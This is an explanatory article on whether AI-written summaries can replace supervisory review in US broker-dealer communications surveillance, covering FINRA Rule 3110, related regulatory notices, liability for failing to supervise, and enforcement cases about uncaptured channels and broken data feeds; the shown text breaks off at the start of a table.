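# Using AI summaries in broker-dealer surveillance, and whether they can replace supervisory review

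## How broker-dealer surveillance works and where AI summaries enter it

A broker-dealer is a firm registered in the United States to trade securities for customers or for itself. It has to supervise its staff, including what they write to customers and what they trade. Surveillance is the part of that supervision done with software. A system copies messages, calls, orders and trades, picks out the small share that might show misconduct, and passes it to people who decide what to do. Many firms now add a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can generate text. An AI summary is what such a model writes when it condenses an alert, a conversation, a case file or a period's results. The practical question is how much of a supervisor's own reading these summaries can replace.

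The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. It oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit self-regulatory organization that writes conduct rules for broker-dealers, examines them and enforces the rules. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered persons, according to *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* by Robert Cook, who heads FINRA. A registered principal is someone qualified and registered with FINRA to supervise a firm's securities business. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have written supervisory procedures, which set out how it supervises. According to FINRA's guidance page *Supervision*, these procedures should describe who is responsible for each review, what that person does, how often, and how they document it.

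### One chat message, from capture to record

Suppose a representative writes to a retail customer on the firm's chat system, "I guarantee you'll have your money back by June." FINRA Rule 2210, which covers communications, forbids promissory statements in any message a firm sends. But a message to one customer counts as correspondence, which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) defines as a written communication to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days. Rule 2210 does not require a principal to approve correspondence before it is sent, so if the firm catches this message, it will probably do so afterwards.

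The first step is capture, in which software connected to the chat system copies the message along with its sender, recipient and time. It can copy only from channels the firm has connected. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* gives results from interviews that the vendor Saifr commissioned at 16 firms. Most of those firms capture email, Bloomberg messages, Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar channels, and turn phone calls into text. They generally don't monitor full video, and personal WhatsApp and Signal remain hard to capture, so firms forbid them.

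The copy then goes into an archive with many others. One interviewee said, "every time you hit the enter button, that's a message." In the small informal survey behind *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), large firms told the trade association SIFMA that they retain 28 million communications on one typical weekday.

Detection software scans this material. A word list, or lexicon, flags the example because it contains "guarantee". A statistical model might instead score the whole exchange by how closely it resembles past misconduct, or by how far it departs from the representative's usual behaviour. Other rules check orders and executions for patterns such as a trader buying just before a large customer order. Each method produces an alert, which contains the flagged item and the reason it was flagged, and goes into someone's queue.

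A first reviewer, often called a Level 1 or L1 analyst, opens the alert, reads the message and some of its context, and either closes the alert or passes it on. A second reviewer, usually more senior, also examines the customer's account, the representative's earlier alerts and the trades that followed. If earlier messages show the representative and customer discussing a Treasury bill that matures in May, the firm may well close the alert with a reminder about wording, but if they show a private loan to the representative's friend, the firm has a serious case. The decision to close, investigate or escalate is called the disposition. The firm records it with the reviewer's name, the date and the reason. A supervisory owner, normally a registered principal named in the procedures, is responsible for the review. The number of levels and their names vary by firm.

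### Words, trades and false alarms

Communications surveillance examines words, while trade surveillance examines orders and executions. A chat message may reveal intent but is often ambiguous. Trade records give exact prices and times but don't show why a trade was made. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes trade surveillance as still relying mainly on static rules and simple statistical thresholds, which work poorly when traders deliberately make their activity resemble a legitimate strategy.

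Firms use language models mostly to monitor communications. *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (1LoD, 2026), a vendor-sponsored study of surveillance at global banks, attributes this to current systems handling text and conversation better than highly structured trading data. Some misconduct is visible only when a reviewer has both communications and trading data. Establishing front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's order, usually requires connecting the trade with the conversation in which the trader learned of the order. Yet 48% of firms in the same survey had not linked any of their surveillance controls. At these firms, a chat summary can be accurate and still omit the trade because the model had no access to it.

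Most alerts on either side are false positives. A-Team Insight describes one large institution that scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500 a day. Interviewees across the 16 firms put their false-positive rates above 90%, some as high as 99%. At those rates, roughly 55 to 550 of the 5,500 alerts would point to a real problem.

Bad tools explain part of this, but the rarity of misconduct would be enough to cause it. The vendor Theta Lake suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that 0.01% of corporate email involves actual bad behaviour. At that rate, 100 of every million messages are bad. Suppose a very good detector flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless messages. Because nearly a million messages are harmless, it also produces about 1,000 false alerts, which make up 92% of the queue.

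Word lists add their own errors because they match terms regardless of context. MirrorWeb, another vendor, gives the example of "guarantee" in *The complete guide to reducing false positives in communications monitoring*. A list flags the word in a harmless sentence but misses a promise that someone phrases differently or splits across two messages.

Published false-positive rates deserve some caution. Lambert (2025), in *Survey Sees Compliance "Alert Fatigue"*, reports that about 70% of respondents from 20 banks and broker-dealers had false-positive rates above 25%, a threshold far below 90%. An older PwC survey, cited in NICE Actimize's *Smarter Communications Surveillance with AI White Paper*, put the rate at 99.99% of 40 million alerts at 17 banks. The two surveys are probably counting different things. Where "false positive" just means an alert that a reviewer closed, the count also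 includes real problems closed by mistake.

### How a language model writes a summary

The surveillance software sends the model the source text and an instruction, such as to condense the conversation into five sentences and mention any promise to a customer. From these, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software adds one of the more likely options to the text, and the model calculates again until the summary is done.

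Training makes the model very good at writing competent prose, but nothing in the generation process compares the finished sentence with the chat unless the firm builds a separate check. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, since a wrong name or an invented amount reads as smoothly as a correct one. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its 2026 oversight report, calls this hallucination and defines it as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Fabrication is the plainer term for a statement that the source does not support.

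Omissions are harder to notice than fabricated details because they leave nothing in the summary for a reader to check against the original. For example, a model could condense the example message and its thread to "The representative and the customer discussed the expected repayment date of an investment." That sentence contains nothing false, but it leaves out the guarantee.

The output also varies. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms*, a law-firm memorandum, points out that the same prompt can produce different text at different times, and that there is often no single correct answer to test against. A summary that omits a guarantee might include it when generated again. A firm has to test summaries of its own material to find out how often they contain fabrications or omissions.

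### Four uses, and what each takes out of view

The smallest use of AI summaries is a two- or three-sentence note for the L1 analyst on what the system flagged in a single alert and why it might matter. An analyst who reads only the note doesn't see the exact wording, which is most of the evidence in a chat message. For example, "should be fine" and "will be fine" can easily become the same phrase in a note. The note saves little time on a short message, though the original is also quick to check.

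When a model condenses a long conversation, such as a three-week chat thread or a forty-minute call, into a paragraph, the reader loses the order of events, the gaps between replies, and every passage the summary omits. With a call, the reader also loses the speakers' voices, and the transcript being summarized may contain errors. One firm told A-Team Insight that its AI transcription was more than 92% accurate. If that figure counts words, up to one word in thirteen could be wrong, including words such as "not" that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

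A model can summarise a whole case file for a second reviewer, including messages, trades, account history, and earlier alerts and their dispositions. The reviewer then no longer sees where the documents disagree or which documents were in the file. If the file already contains AI-written notes from the first review, the model is summarising summaries, and it cannot recover a fact those notes left out unless the original message is also in the file.

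The periodic digest gives managers the month's alert counts, themes and notable cases. They don't see the individual alerts, and normally see none of the closed ones. The digest can report falling volumes in a quiet category and omit a single serious message in it. FINRA explains that Rule 3120 already requires a designated principal to submit a report to senior management at least once a year, with a summary of test results and significant exceptions. With an AI digest, the model may select what counts as significant before any principal has looked.

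All four describe material and leave the decision to a person. A tool that adds "low risk, recommend closing" goes beyond description because the reviewer starts from a proposed answer, and one that closes the alert itself removes the reviewer from the decision. FINRA's (2025) chart of 14 common types of generative AI use at its member firms likewise lists summarization separately from classification (sorting items into predefined categories) and workflow automation.

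These distinctions are less clear in actual products. 1LoD describes AI agents that, on their own, gather data around an alert, draft the narrative and run a first quality check. Vendors already sell managed services in which agents replace L1 analysts, and 1LoD says that banks, mostly mid-sized ones, are adopting them. Even a plain summary influences the decision by what it leaves out. Still, a firm can ask of any product whether a person makes each disposition and what material that person bases it on.

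### How common the practice is

FINRA reported in December 2025 that "Summarization and Information Extraction" was the top generative AI use among its member firms. That finding covers every department, so it is weak evidence about surveillance in particular.

The best figures on surveillance come from the 1LoD survey, though its respondents are global banks, not a sample of US broker-dealers. 1LoD reports that the leading banks routinely use language models to summarise alerts and draft narratives. *Surveillance at a crossroads* (Clarke, 2026), written for the survey's sponsor, Global Relay, reports that around 70% of firms are piloting or actively deploying AI in electronic communications and voice surveillance. No respondent called AI fully embedded, and a surveillance head at a European bank described several initiatives but "very few that you would call truly operational."

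In a March 2025 Global Relay survey, 31% of respondents were using AI for communications surveillance or planned to within a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Almost one third of financial firms embrace AI for communications compliance* (2025). By June 2026, 54% of the firms not yet using AI for compliance or surveillance planned to introduce it within twelve months, according to a Business Wire release on a later Global Relay survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't show a trend. *Communications Surveillance Benchmarking Report* (Parry, Lappage and Jellil, 2025) lists summarization among the fast-growing uses at 43 global institutions. None of these figures measures how many US broker-dealers use AI summaries in surveillance, and "AI" in them also includes transcription, translation and alert filtering. Filtering alone can remove most alerts before anyone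 reads a summary. One firm in the A-Team interviews cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a language model.

FINRA itself uses AI summaries. It gave all staff its internal chat tool, FILLIP, in May 2025, and by October about 40% of employees used it each week, according to Cook. Another tool summarises the more than 10,000 investor complaints that FINRA receives directly each year, so that investigators can respond faster. According to FINRA (2026), a person must review the output of every such tool.

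### The case for summaries

The argument for AI summaries starts with the number of alerts. Taking hypothetical review times to show the scale, if each of those 5,500 daily alerts took three minutes, a firm would need 275 hours of reading a day, or about 34 people doing nothing else. At one minute each, it would need about 92 hours. Reviewers and managers in the A-Team interviews said they spend 40% to 60% of their time on alerts that prove to be non-issues, and several admitted that their highest-risk areas got too little attention as a result. 1LoD also attributes most of the cost and effort of surveillance to L1 review.

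Human reviewers also miss things, which critics of summaries sometimes overlook. Theta Lake describes a reviewer who has dismissed 500 false alarms and then dismisses the next alert, which was the fraud. Theta Lake sells an alternative, but the worry is reasonable. A good summary that puts the troubling sentence at the top might reveal a problem that a bored reviewer would miss in the full thread.

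However, summaries save time mainly by letting reviewers skip some of the original text. A reviewer who reads the summary and then the whole source saves no time, and 1LoD's report argues that human oversight of AI output just moves the bottleneck to the next step. In a foreword to the report, Richard Littlechild of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority calls technology "an enhancer, not a replacement" for human expertise and judgement.

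The case for summaries is strongest on long threads. A word list may flag one line out of several hundred, and an analyst with a full queue may read only a few messages around it. A model can process the entire thread and include the remark from two weeks earlier that shows the flagged "guarantee" was about a Treasury bill or a friend's loan. A summary may therefore show the reviewer more of the conversation than they would otherwise have seen.

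## Establish what the supervision rules require

FINRA wrote most of the text that governs AI summaries before language models could produce usable ones, and the sources differ in authority. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act, a federal statute, lets the SEC punish firms and supervisors for failing to supervise. FINRA Rule 3110, including its numbered supplementary material, binds every member firm. Regulatory notices explain how FINRA interprets its rules. Guidance in a notice can't create new duties, but a firm that ignores it may find it harder to show that its supervisory system is reasonable. FINRA's annual oversight report has even less authority because it mostly collects observations and practices for firms to consider.

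### A reasonable system, with names attached

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with the securities laws and FINRA's rules, and it gives the firm final responsibility for supervision. The firm must put a registered principal in charge of each type of business that requires registration, assign every registered person to a supervisor, and make reasonable efforts to determine that its supervisors have the experience or training for the work.

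The current rule requires a "reasonably designed" system, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which announced the rule, accepts that no system can guarantee compliance throughout a firm. The notice repeats an older formula, that the system must be "a product of sound thinking and within the bounds of common sense", given the firm's particular business. A single missed message therefore doesn't prove a breach, whether an analyst or a model missed it. But the standard applies to the design itself, so a firm that adopts AI summaries without asking how often they leave things out could be in breach before it misses any misconduct.

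The firm must also establish, maintain and enforce written procedures, and promptly amend them when its supervisory system changes. If analysts used to read flagged messages and now read summaries of them, the system has changed. Procedures that still describe reading the message are out of date, and the firm departs from them every time an analyst closes an alert on the summary alone. An examiner could find this violation by comparing the procedures with what analysts do, without forming a view about AI.

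Rule 3110 also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities and from reporting to, or having their pay set by, someone they supervise. There are exceptions for firms too small to comply and for some very senior people. FINRA wrote this with human reviewers in mind, but by the same reasoning, the head of a trading desk shouldn't write the instructions that determine what a summary of the desk's own chats includes.

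### Transactions

Rule 3110(b)(2) requires procedures under which a registered principal reviews all transactions in the firm's investment banking or securities business and records the review in writing. Taken literally, that would be impossible at a large firm, so Supplementary Material .05 lets firms use a risk-based system. A firm needn't review each transaction in detail if the system gives it enough information to focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation.

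Software usually selects the transactions for further review. If it uses parameters to do so, Notice 14-10 requires a principal to review those parameters and document the review. The principal is also responsible for any flaw in the criteria that keeps the system from being reasonably designed.

A separate provision, 3110(d), covers insider trading and manipulation. Firms must have a process to identify suspect trades in their own accounts, their employees' accounts and certain accounts of employees' relatives, and must promptly investigate any such trade. Firms can sort flagged trades before investigating, since FINRA refers to procedures with criteria for deciding which of them merit further review. An AI summary could help with that sorting, but it could hardly serve as the investigation, whose purpose is to determine whether someone broke the law.

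### Correspondence and internal messages

Rule 3110(b)(4), which covers the review of communications, is the provision that matters most for summaries. For correspondence with the public, the firm's procedures must require review that properly identifies customer complaints, instructions, funds and securities, and any subject that must be reviewed under FINRA rules or federal law. For internal messages, the review must properly identify only that last category.

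The representative in the earlier example wrote, "I guarantee you'll have your money back by June." If the customer replies in July, "You promised me my money, and I want to complain," the reply is a complaint and clearly falls within (b)(4). So does the instruction "sell the fund and wire the cash to my sister." It is less clear that (b)(4) covers the guarantee itself. FINRA's Notice 14-10 gives examples of subjects that require review, such as discussions between research and other departments about a report's contents, and changes of account name on an order. A guarantee to one customer isn't among the examples, though the notice says the list is not exhaustive.

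Supplementary Material .06 also tells a firm to use risk-based principles to decide how much more of its correspondence it needs to review. A firm that sells to retail customers would have trouble defending a decision to ignore guarantees that Rule 2210 forbids. If a firm doesn't review all correspondence before staff send it, as many don't, it must train staff on its procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up.

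The last sentence of (b)(4) requires a registered principal to conduct the reviews and the firm to evidence them in writing, on paper or electronically. Under Supplementary Material .07, that evidence must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. Supplementary Material .07 ends with the sentence that opponents of summaries quote most readily: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review."

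FINRA doesn't say what would be sufficient. It probably means something close to a review in which a qualified person examines enough of the source record to reach an independent judgement. This can be called "substantive review", but the rule doesn't use that term or set a minimum amount of reading.

Under Supplementary Material .08, a principal may delegate review functions to unregistered people, so a firm can staff its first level of review with analysts. The principal remains ultimately responsible, must take reasonable steps to ensure the analysts do the work properly, and should keep enough evidence to show overall control. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), the main guidance on reviewing electronic communications, adds that the firm needs a protocol for escalating regulatory issues to the supervisor. Reviewers must have enough knowledge, experience and training, which a firm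 might show through their licences, years in the industry or familiarity with its products.

A language model doesn't fit this description, because the delegation provision refers to "persons" and a model has no years of service to check. FINRA treats software separately, as a tool the supervisor uses.

### Who answers for a deficient word list

In Notice 07-59, FINRA describes two ways of choosing which messages to review, a word list and a random sample, and recommends that firms consider combining them because each has weaknesses. In 2007, word lists couldn't detect words in encrypted attachments or images, and a representative could defeat them by avoiding the listed words. FINRA sets no minimum percentage for random samples. It expects firms to evaluate a word list periodically, understand its limits and consider what further review those limits call for. A firm that lacks confidence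 in its list should consider adding random review. A firm that buys its system from a vendor remains responsible for whether it works.

Under the same notice, a firm using a word list may decide that it needn't review every "hit" to keep its system effective, provided that it records the rationale in its policies and procedures. This matters a good deal for summaries because it means FINRA has accepted since 2007 that some flagged messages may go unread. FINRA also warns that following the guidance gives no safe harbor, or assured protection, if a firm's supervision turns out to be deficient.

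Notice 14-10 treats using an electronic tool to review communications as "a direct exercise of supervision by the supervisor", even when a delegate operates the tool. The supervisor is responsible for any deficiency in the tool's criteria that keeps the system from being reasonably designed. Suppose a list of search terms includes "guarantee" but not "promise", and for a year the tool misses messages like "I promise you'll get it all back." The supervisor can't blame the vendor who wrote the list. But an omission counts against the supervisor only if it makes the system unreasonable, and leaving out one obscure slang term probably wouldn't.

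FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-53* (2007) gives the most concrete account of what a supervisor must do with an automated tool. The notice concerns deferred variable annuities, a type of insurance-based investment, but its passage on automated supervision also covers firms that rely on such systems for "other rules", and Notice 14-10 cites it on automated review generally. At a minimum, one or more principals must approve the criteria the system uses, audit and update the system as necessary, and review the exception reports it produces. The firm must also train principals to interpret those reports.

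FINRA's reasoning about responsibility applies fully to AI summaries because it doesn't depend on the tool being a word list. If a summary omits the guarantee and an analyst closes the alert, saying that the model left it out is no better an answer than saying that the word wasn't on the list.

Approving the criteria is harder. A principal can read a word list and know exactly what it will flag. The nearest equivalent for a summary is the instruction to the model, such as "mention any promise to a customer", but the output varies, so a principal who approves the wording learns little about what the summaries will contain. Most of the assurance has to come from auditing, which means comparing a good number of summaries with their sources.

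Principals have worked from exception reports for decades, which is a precedent for reviewing trades from condensed information. But a typical exception report extracts fixed fields by fixed rules, so the same trade always produces the same line and the principal knows what the report leaves out. An AI summary can omit different kinds of information from one conversation to the next.

When a reviewer isn't fluent in the language of an email, FINRA says the firm should obtain "proper independent interpretation and review" from someone other than the author or recipient. So FINRA has accepted that a reviewer may depend on someone else's version of a message. But a translator tries to convey the whole message, while a summary leaves most of it out, and deciding what can safely be left out is a large part of the reviewer's job.

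### "Should" and "may consider"

FINRA has come close to explicitly endorsing surveillance summaries. *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) says that firms may be able to use generative AI to produce reports that summarise potential evidence of misconduct, such as insider trading, for their "(human) compliance personnel". It calls such uses promising but also mentions concerns about accuracy, privacy and bias. It doesn't say whether an analyst may use a summary only to decide which file to open first, or also to close a file without opening it.

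FINRA states that the notice creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. If a firm uses generative AI in its supervisory system, for instance to review electronic correspondence, the notice says its procedures "should address" technology governance, including model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA also says that its rules apply to AI features embedded in third-party products. If the vendor of a message archive adds a "summarise" button and analysts use it, the firm is using generative AI in supervision, even if nobody at the firm decided to adopt it.

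The 2026 oversight report repeats the passage in softer words. Procedures at a firm that relies on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. FINRA has moved model risk management from that sentence to a later list of things firms "may want to consider". The list also includes formal approval of AI uses, robust testing, logs of prompts and outputs, records of which model version was in use, and having people check the outputs.

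The change from "should" to "may" matters little. The report lists Notice 24-09 among its resources and doesn't withdraw it, and both rest on the same duty in Rule 3110. A firm that relies on a tool without ever checking its accuracy will struggle to show sound thinking under either wording. FINRA suggests prompt logs and a human in the loop, but a vendor or consultant who claims that it requires them is overstating the case. The firm must have a reasonable system, and the suggested controls are ways of showing that it does.

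FINRA released the 2026 edition of its oversight report on December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's commentary. The report's wording will need rechecking soon, because a 2027 edition on the same timetable would appear in December 2026.

The SEC also examines broker-dealers, and its fiscal 2027 examination priorities, announced on October 23, list broker-dealer supervision as an area of focus (SEC, 2026). They separately list emerging technologies that may affect compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection, including "super intelligence". The priorities are areas that examiners intend to look at, not standards of conduct. They don't mention surveillance summaries, but AI summaries involve both supervision and emerging technology, so a firm should expect to explain them to examiners.

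### FINRA's proposal on retail communications

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, 2026, contains the most favourable recent language on AI in supervision. In it, FINRA requests comment on proposed changes to Rule 2210. A principal must currently approve most retail communications (those sent to more customers than the correspondence limit) before use. FINRA proposes to let each firm decide, through written risk-based procedures, which retail communications need that approval.

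| Subject | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communications | A principal approves each one before use, with exceptions | The firm's procedures determine which categories need approval first |
| Social media | Static posts need approval, while interactive posts don't | The distinction goes, and the medium becomes one risk factor among several |
| Retail research reports | A qualified reviewer approves them before use | Substantially the same |
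| Content standards | Fair, balanced, and free of false or promissory claims | Unchanged |
| Correspondence and internal messages | Rule 3110(b)(4) governs review | Unchanged |

Firms would weigh factors such as the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the communication, whether it recommends an investment or contains performance data, and any history of problems. They would also have to keep evidence that they followed their procedures.

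FINRA cites AI as one reason for the change. Commenters told it that mandatory approval by a principal is hard to reconcile with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve retail communications. In reply, FINRA writes that generative AI communication tools can form part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if they are "vetted, tested and monitored". It adds that a firm writing procedures for AI-generated communications may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool, which shifts some of the attention from the people who read the messages to those who check the tool.

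The passage supports using AI in supervision, but it concerns communications with the public under Rule 2210 and describes the tools as part of a system. It does not establish that a reviewer can rely on a model's account of a flagged message instead of reading the message. FINRA is still asking firms how they use AI to review communications and what human oversight they apply, which suggests that it hasn't settled its view.

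The notice also gives some evidence of how reliable human review is, because a principal must approve a retail communication before the firm files it with FINRA. FINRA's staff still found problems in 10% of the 172,898 communications that firms had to file after first use between 2023 and 2025, and in 24% of the 4,501 that they had to file before use. Some of the violations were only technical, and the communications were advertisements, not surveillance alerts. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that AI must be nearly perfect to match a principal's review.

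If FINRA goes ahead, a firm that stops approving some retail communications in advance would need training, surveillance and follow-up instead, much as .06 already requires for correspondence. Some of the work would move from advance approval to alert review, where firms most want summaries.

Comments closed on September 11, 2026, but a request for comment does not itself change the rule. FINRA must file a proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and normally has to approve it before it takes effect. FINRA had filed its separate proposal on performance projections by February 2026. Until the SEC approves the new text of Rule 2210, the duty to obtain a principal's approval remains.

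Notice 26-14 does not propose changing the review of correspondence under Rule 3110, but FINRA's wider rule modernisation programme could still change it. Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'* (2026) reports that FINRA has more than 20 initiatives under way and will publish a quarterly agenda with the status and timing of each. A firm should check that agenda for changes to Rule 3110 before it finalises new procedures.

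### Liability for failing to supervise

A firm can violate Rule 3110 by having an inadequate supervisory system, even if its staff commit no misconduct. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Exchange Act, by contrast, applies when a person breaks the securities laws and someone with supervisory responsibility has failed reasonably to supervise that person with a view to preventing the violation. The SEC can then censure the firm, limit its activities, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration. Section 15(b)(6) lets the SEC impose similar sanctions on individual supervisors, including a bar from the industry.

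Under the statute, a supervisor has a defence if two conditions hold. First, there must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". Second, the supervisor must have reasonably carried out the duties those procedures assigned, without reasonable cause to believe that people weren't complying with the procedures.

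AI summaries can undermine either condition. If the procedures tell analysts to read each flagged message, but the supervisor knows they read summaries instead, the supervisor has cause to believe that people aren't following the procedures, however good those procedures are. If the procedures allow analysts to close alerts based on summaries, and everyone complies, the question is whether one could reasonably expect such a system to detect a forbidden guarantee. A firm that had tested its summaries on messages known to contain guarantees would have evidence to offer. A firm that had relied on the vendor's assurances would have much less, and a firm whose own tests had revealed frequent omissions would be worse off than if it had never written the practice into its procedures.

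The phrase "insofar as practicable" helps the firm to some extent, since the statute doesn't require supervisors to catch everything. If nobody would otherwise have read a message, a summary improves on what was practicable before, but the phrase is a weaker excuse for relying on a summary when the supervisor could easily open and read a two-line original.

Cook's remarks on business messages sent outside approved channels suggest how FINRA thinks about enforcement. He said FINRA looks at whether a firm maintains reasonable policies and procedures, and accepts that even a robust programme won't stop every individual. According to Mondaq, he said FINRA will still bring cases where it finds underlying misconduct or a genuine breakdown in supervision. A firm shouldn't assume he would extend the same tolerance to flagged messages, which are already in its archive.

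### Does closing an alert on a summary count as review?

Under .05 and .06, a firm decides how much to review based on risk, and FINRA has said more than once that it doesn't require firms to review every communication. For messages that surveillance software doesn't select, FINRA accepts an electronic record that the system reviewed them. Defenders of summaries argue that if a firm may leave a message entirely to software, an analyst who reads a summary of it does more than the rule requires and improves supervision.

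Until 1998, according to FINRA, firms had to review all of their representatives' correspondence about soliciting or executing securities transactions, so the defenders aren't quite right when they sometimes say that the rules never required anyone to read everything. The regulators relaxed the requirement because the growth of email had made it difficult to follow. This history arguably helps the defenders more than their own version does, because it gives them a precedent for reducing required review when volume grows.

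This argument holds for unflagged messages and for the parts of a long thread that an analyst would otherwise skip. It is weaker for alerts. The permission to leave messages unread belongs to the firm, which decides in advance which categories it will apply to and documents its reasons. That permission doesn't let an analyst with a full queue choose to leave an individual alert unread.

The opposing view is that a person must read the original message behind each alert. Software has already screened the message, and the firm's procedures have sent it to a person because the screening wasn't enough. That person's review is the one (b)(4) requires, and nobody will read the original later. On this view, if merely opening a message isn't sufficient review, a reviewer can't meet the requirement by closing the alert without opening the message at all.

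An analyst might read an AI summary saying that "the representative and the customer discussed the expected repayment date of an investment" and close the alert. The log would show the analyst's name, the message, the date and that no further action was taken. That is everything .07 requires, yet nobody at the firm would have read the word "guarantee" in the message. The delegation provision is based on the assumption that at least one trained person has seen the message. That is true when a human analyst writes a note for a principal, but it may not be when an AI writes the summary.

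This argument is strong, though the text doesn't quite prove it. FINRA's remark about opening messages was aimed at reviewers who click through a queue without reading. Someone who studies an accurate summary may learn more than those reviewers do. FINRA has also allowed firms to leave some word-list hits unreviewed, so an alert doesn't always oblige someone to read the message. Alerts also depend partly on how the firm designs its system. The firm mentioned earlier that used a language model to cut its alerts by 98% presumably doesn't have people read the messages the model filtered out. If that filter is part of the selection process, those messages were never selected for further review, and an electronic log may be all the evidence the firm needs.

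A firm could try to describe summaries in the same way. Its procedures might say that analysts scan summaries to choose which messages to review, so an alert closed at that stage was not chosen. Nothing in Rule 3110 prohibits this, and it may be the best legal argument for closing alerts on summaries. But the firm has to justify the scanning stage as a selection method, with a documented rationale and evidence that it catches the messages that need review. It can't then record the closed alerts as messages that an analyst reviewed. It also still has to identify and handle complaints, customer instructions and the other subjects named in (b)(4), so the stage fails if a summary turns "I want to complain" into "the customer expressed concern".

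Several points are settled whichever view one takes. The firm and its principals are responsible for the summary, just as they would be for a word list, and the written procedures must describe what analysts actually do. When someone reviews a communication, the record must identify that communication, so keeping only the summary isn't enough. A person doesn't have to read every unflagged message.

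Rule 3110 and the notices leave open whether a qualified person who reads only an AI summary of a flagged message has reviewed that message. They also set no accuracy threshold above which reading the summary would count as review. In Notice 24-09, FINRA invites firms that find its rules ambiguous for a particular use of generative AI to request an interpretation. A firm that plans to close alerts based on summaries alone has good reason to request one before it changes its procedures.

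## Check that the summary's sources are complete

A language model can summarize only the text that software gives it, so a summary can match that text and still mislead if part of the conversation is missing. Suppose a representative wrote "I guarantee you'll have your money back by June" in the firm's chat system, and the customer complained in July by texting the representative's own phone. The model receives only the chat and writes, "The customer raised no concerns," which an analyst checking against the chat will find correct.

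A firm has to check source completeness, which is how much of what it should have captured and passed to the model actually arrived. Messages can go missing at many points between the sender and the model. Comparing a summary with its input will reveal anything the model received but left out, but it can't reveal a message that never arrived.

### Channels nobody captures

Some conversations take place on channels the firm has no software to copy. In August 2024, 26 firms agreed to pay more than $390 million combined to settle SEC charges over recordkeeping failures. *TD Private Client Wealth LLC*, an entry in NYU's SEED database of SEC enforcement actions, describes one of the proceedings, in which staff, some of them senior, at three related companies used text messages and WhatsApp on personal devices.

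These conversations aren't in any system where the firm can count messages, so it has to look for indirect signs. In its December oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggests watching for people whose activity on an approved channel drops or stops, and frequently revising the key words that might show someone moving a conversation elsewhere.

FINRA reports that some firms didn't archive or review chats and other non-email messages even on channels they had approved. The usual control is to send a unique phrase through every approved channel, on a schedule and after each software update, then look for it in the archive and in the text prepared for the model. Some firms also simulate a regulator's examination by asking their archive vendor to produce particular records.

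### People missing from the queue

A firm can capture a channel and still fail to review some of its users' messages. TD Private Client Wealth reviewed email through an electronic queue, to which it had to add each new employee's account. FINRA (2024) found that the firm often failed to do this, so about 3.5 million emails from 691 accounts went unreviewed. The firm's procedures didn't list the steps for adding an account, name the department responsible or set a deadline, so several departments misunderstood who was doing what.

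The failings lasted from February 2013 to July 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines TD Private Client Wealth for Email Review Failures* (2023), which quotes FINRA's order. About 43% of employees weren't in the queue within five days of joining. At least 34 waited more than a year, and at least two waited more than five. Compliance staff noticed missing accounts in November 2018 and August 2019 and asked the technology department to add them, but nobody checked that it did, and some weren't added until February 2022. The firm accepted a $600,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to carry out a risk-based review of past email.

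FINRA could order such a review, which suggests that many of the emails still existed, presumably in an archive. If so, comparing the email server with the archive would have shown nothing wrong. An AI summary would have accurately reflected the queue, and its readers would have had no reason to suspect that hundreds of accounts were missing.

A roster check, which compares the personnel list with the list of enrolled accounts, would have caught this. TD made such comparisons only occasionally and by hand, which FINRA considered unreasonable given how many people the firm was hiring. About 860 people joined over the nine and a half years, or roughly 90 a year, so even a firm of modest size probably needs an automatic check. It should run whenever someone joins, changes desk or leaves, and should include contractors and shared mailboxes. When the check finds a gap, someone has to confirm in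 the queue itself that the repair worked.

### Feeds that fail quietly

A feed is an automatic transfer of data from one system to another. A complete stop is fairly easy to notice, but a feed can omit some of its data for years before anyone notices, as happened at JPMorgan.

In June 2021, while adding a new exchange, J.P. Morgan Securities discovered that its surveillance systems weren't receiving all of its order and trade data. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found gaps on at least 30 trading venues worldwide, some dating back to at least 2014. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), the firm failed to surveil more than 99% of the order messages on one US exchange between 2014 and 2021, which amounted to billions of messages.

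The firm hadn't configured certain feeds to bring complete data into its surveillance tools. Its quarterly reconciliation process exempted data that came directly from exchanges because the firm considered it a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchanges' data may well have been accurate, but the firm's own systems could still have failed to load it.

On March 14, 2024, two banking regulators issued fines over the same gaps. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the group's main bank through a *Consent Order*, and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the parent company.

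| Regulator | Company | Period of the failings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
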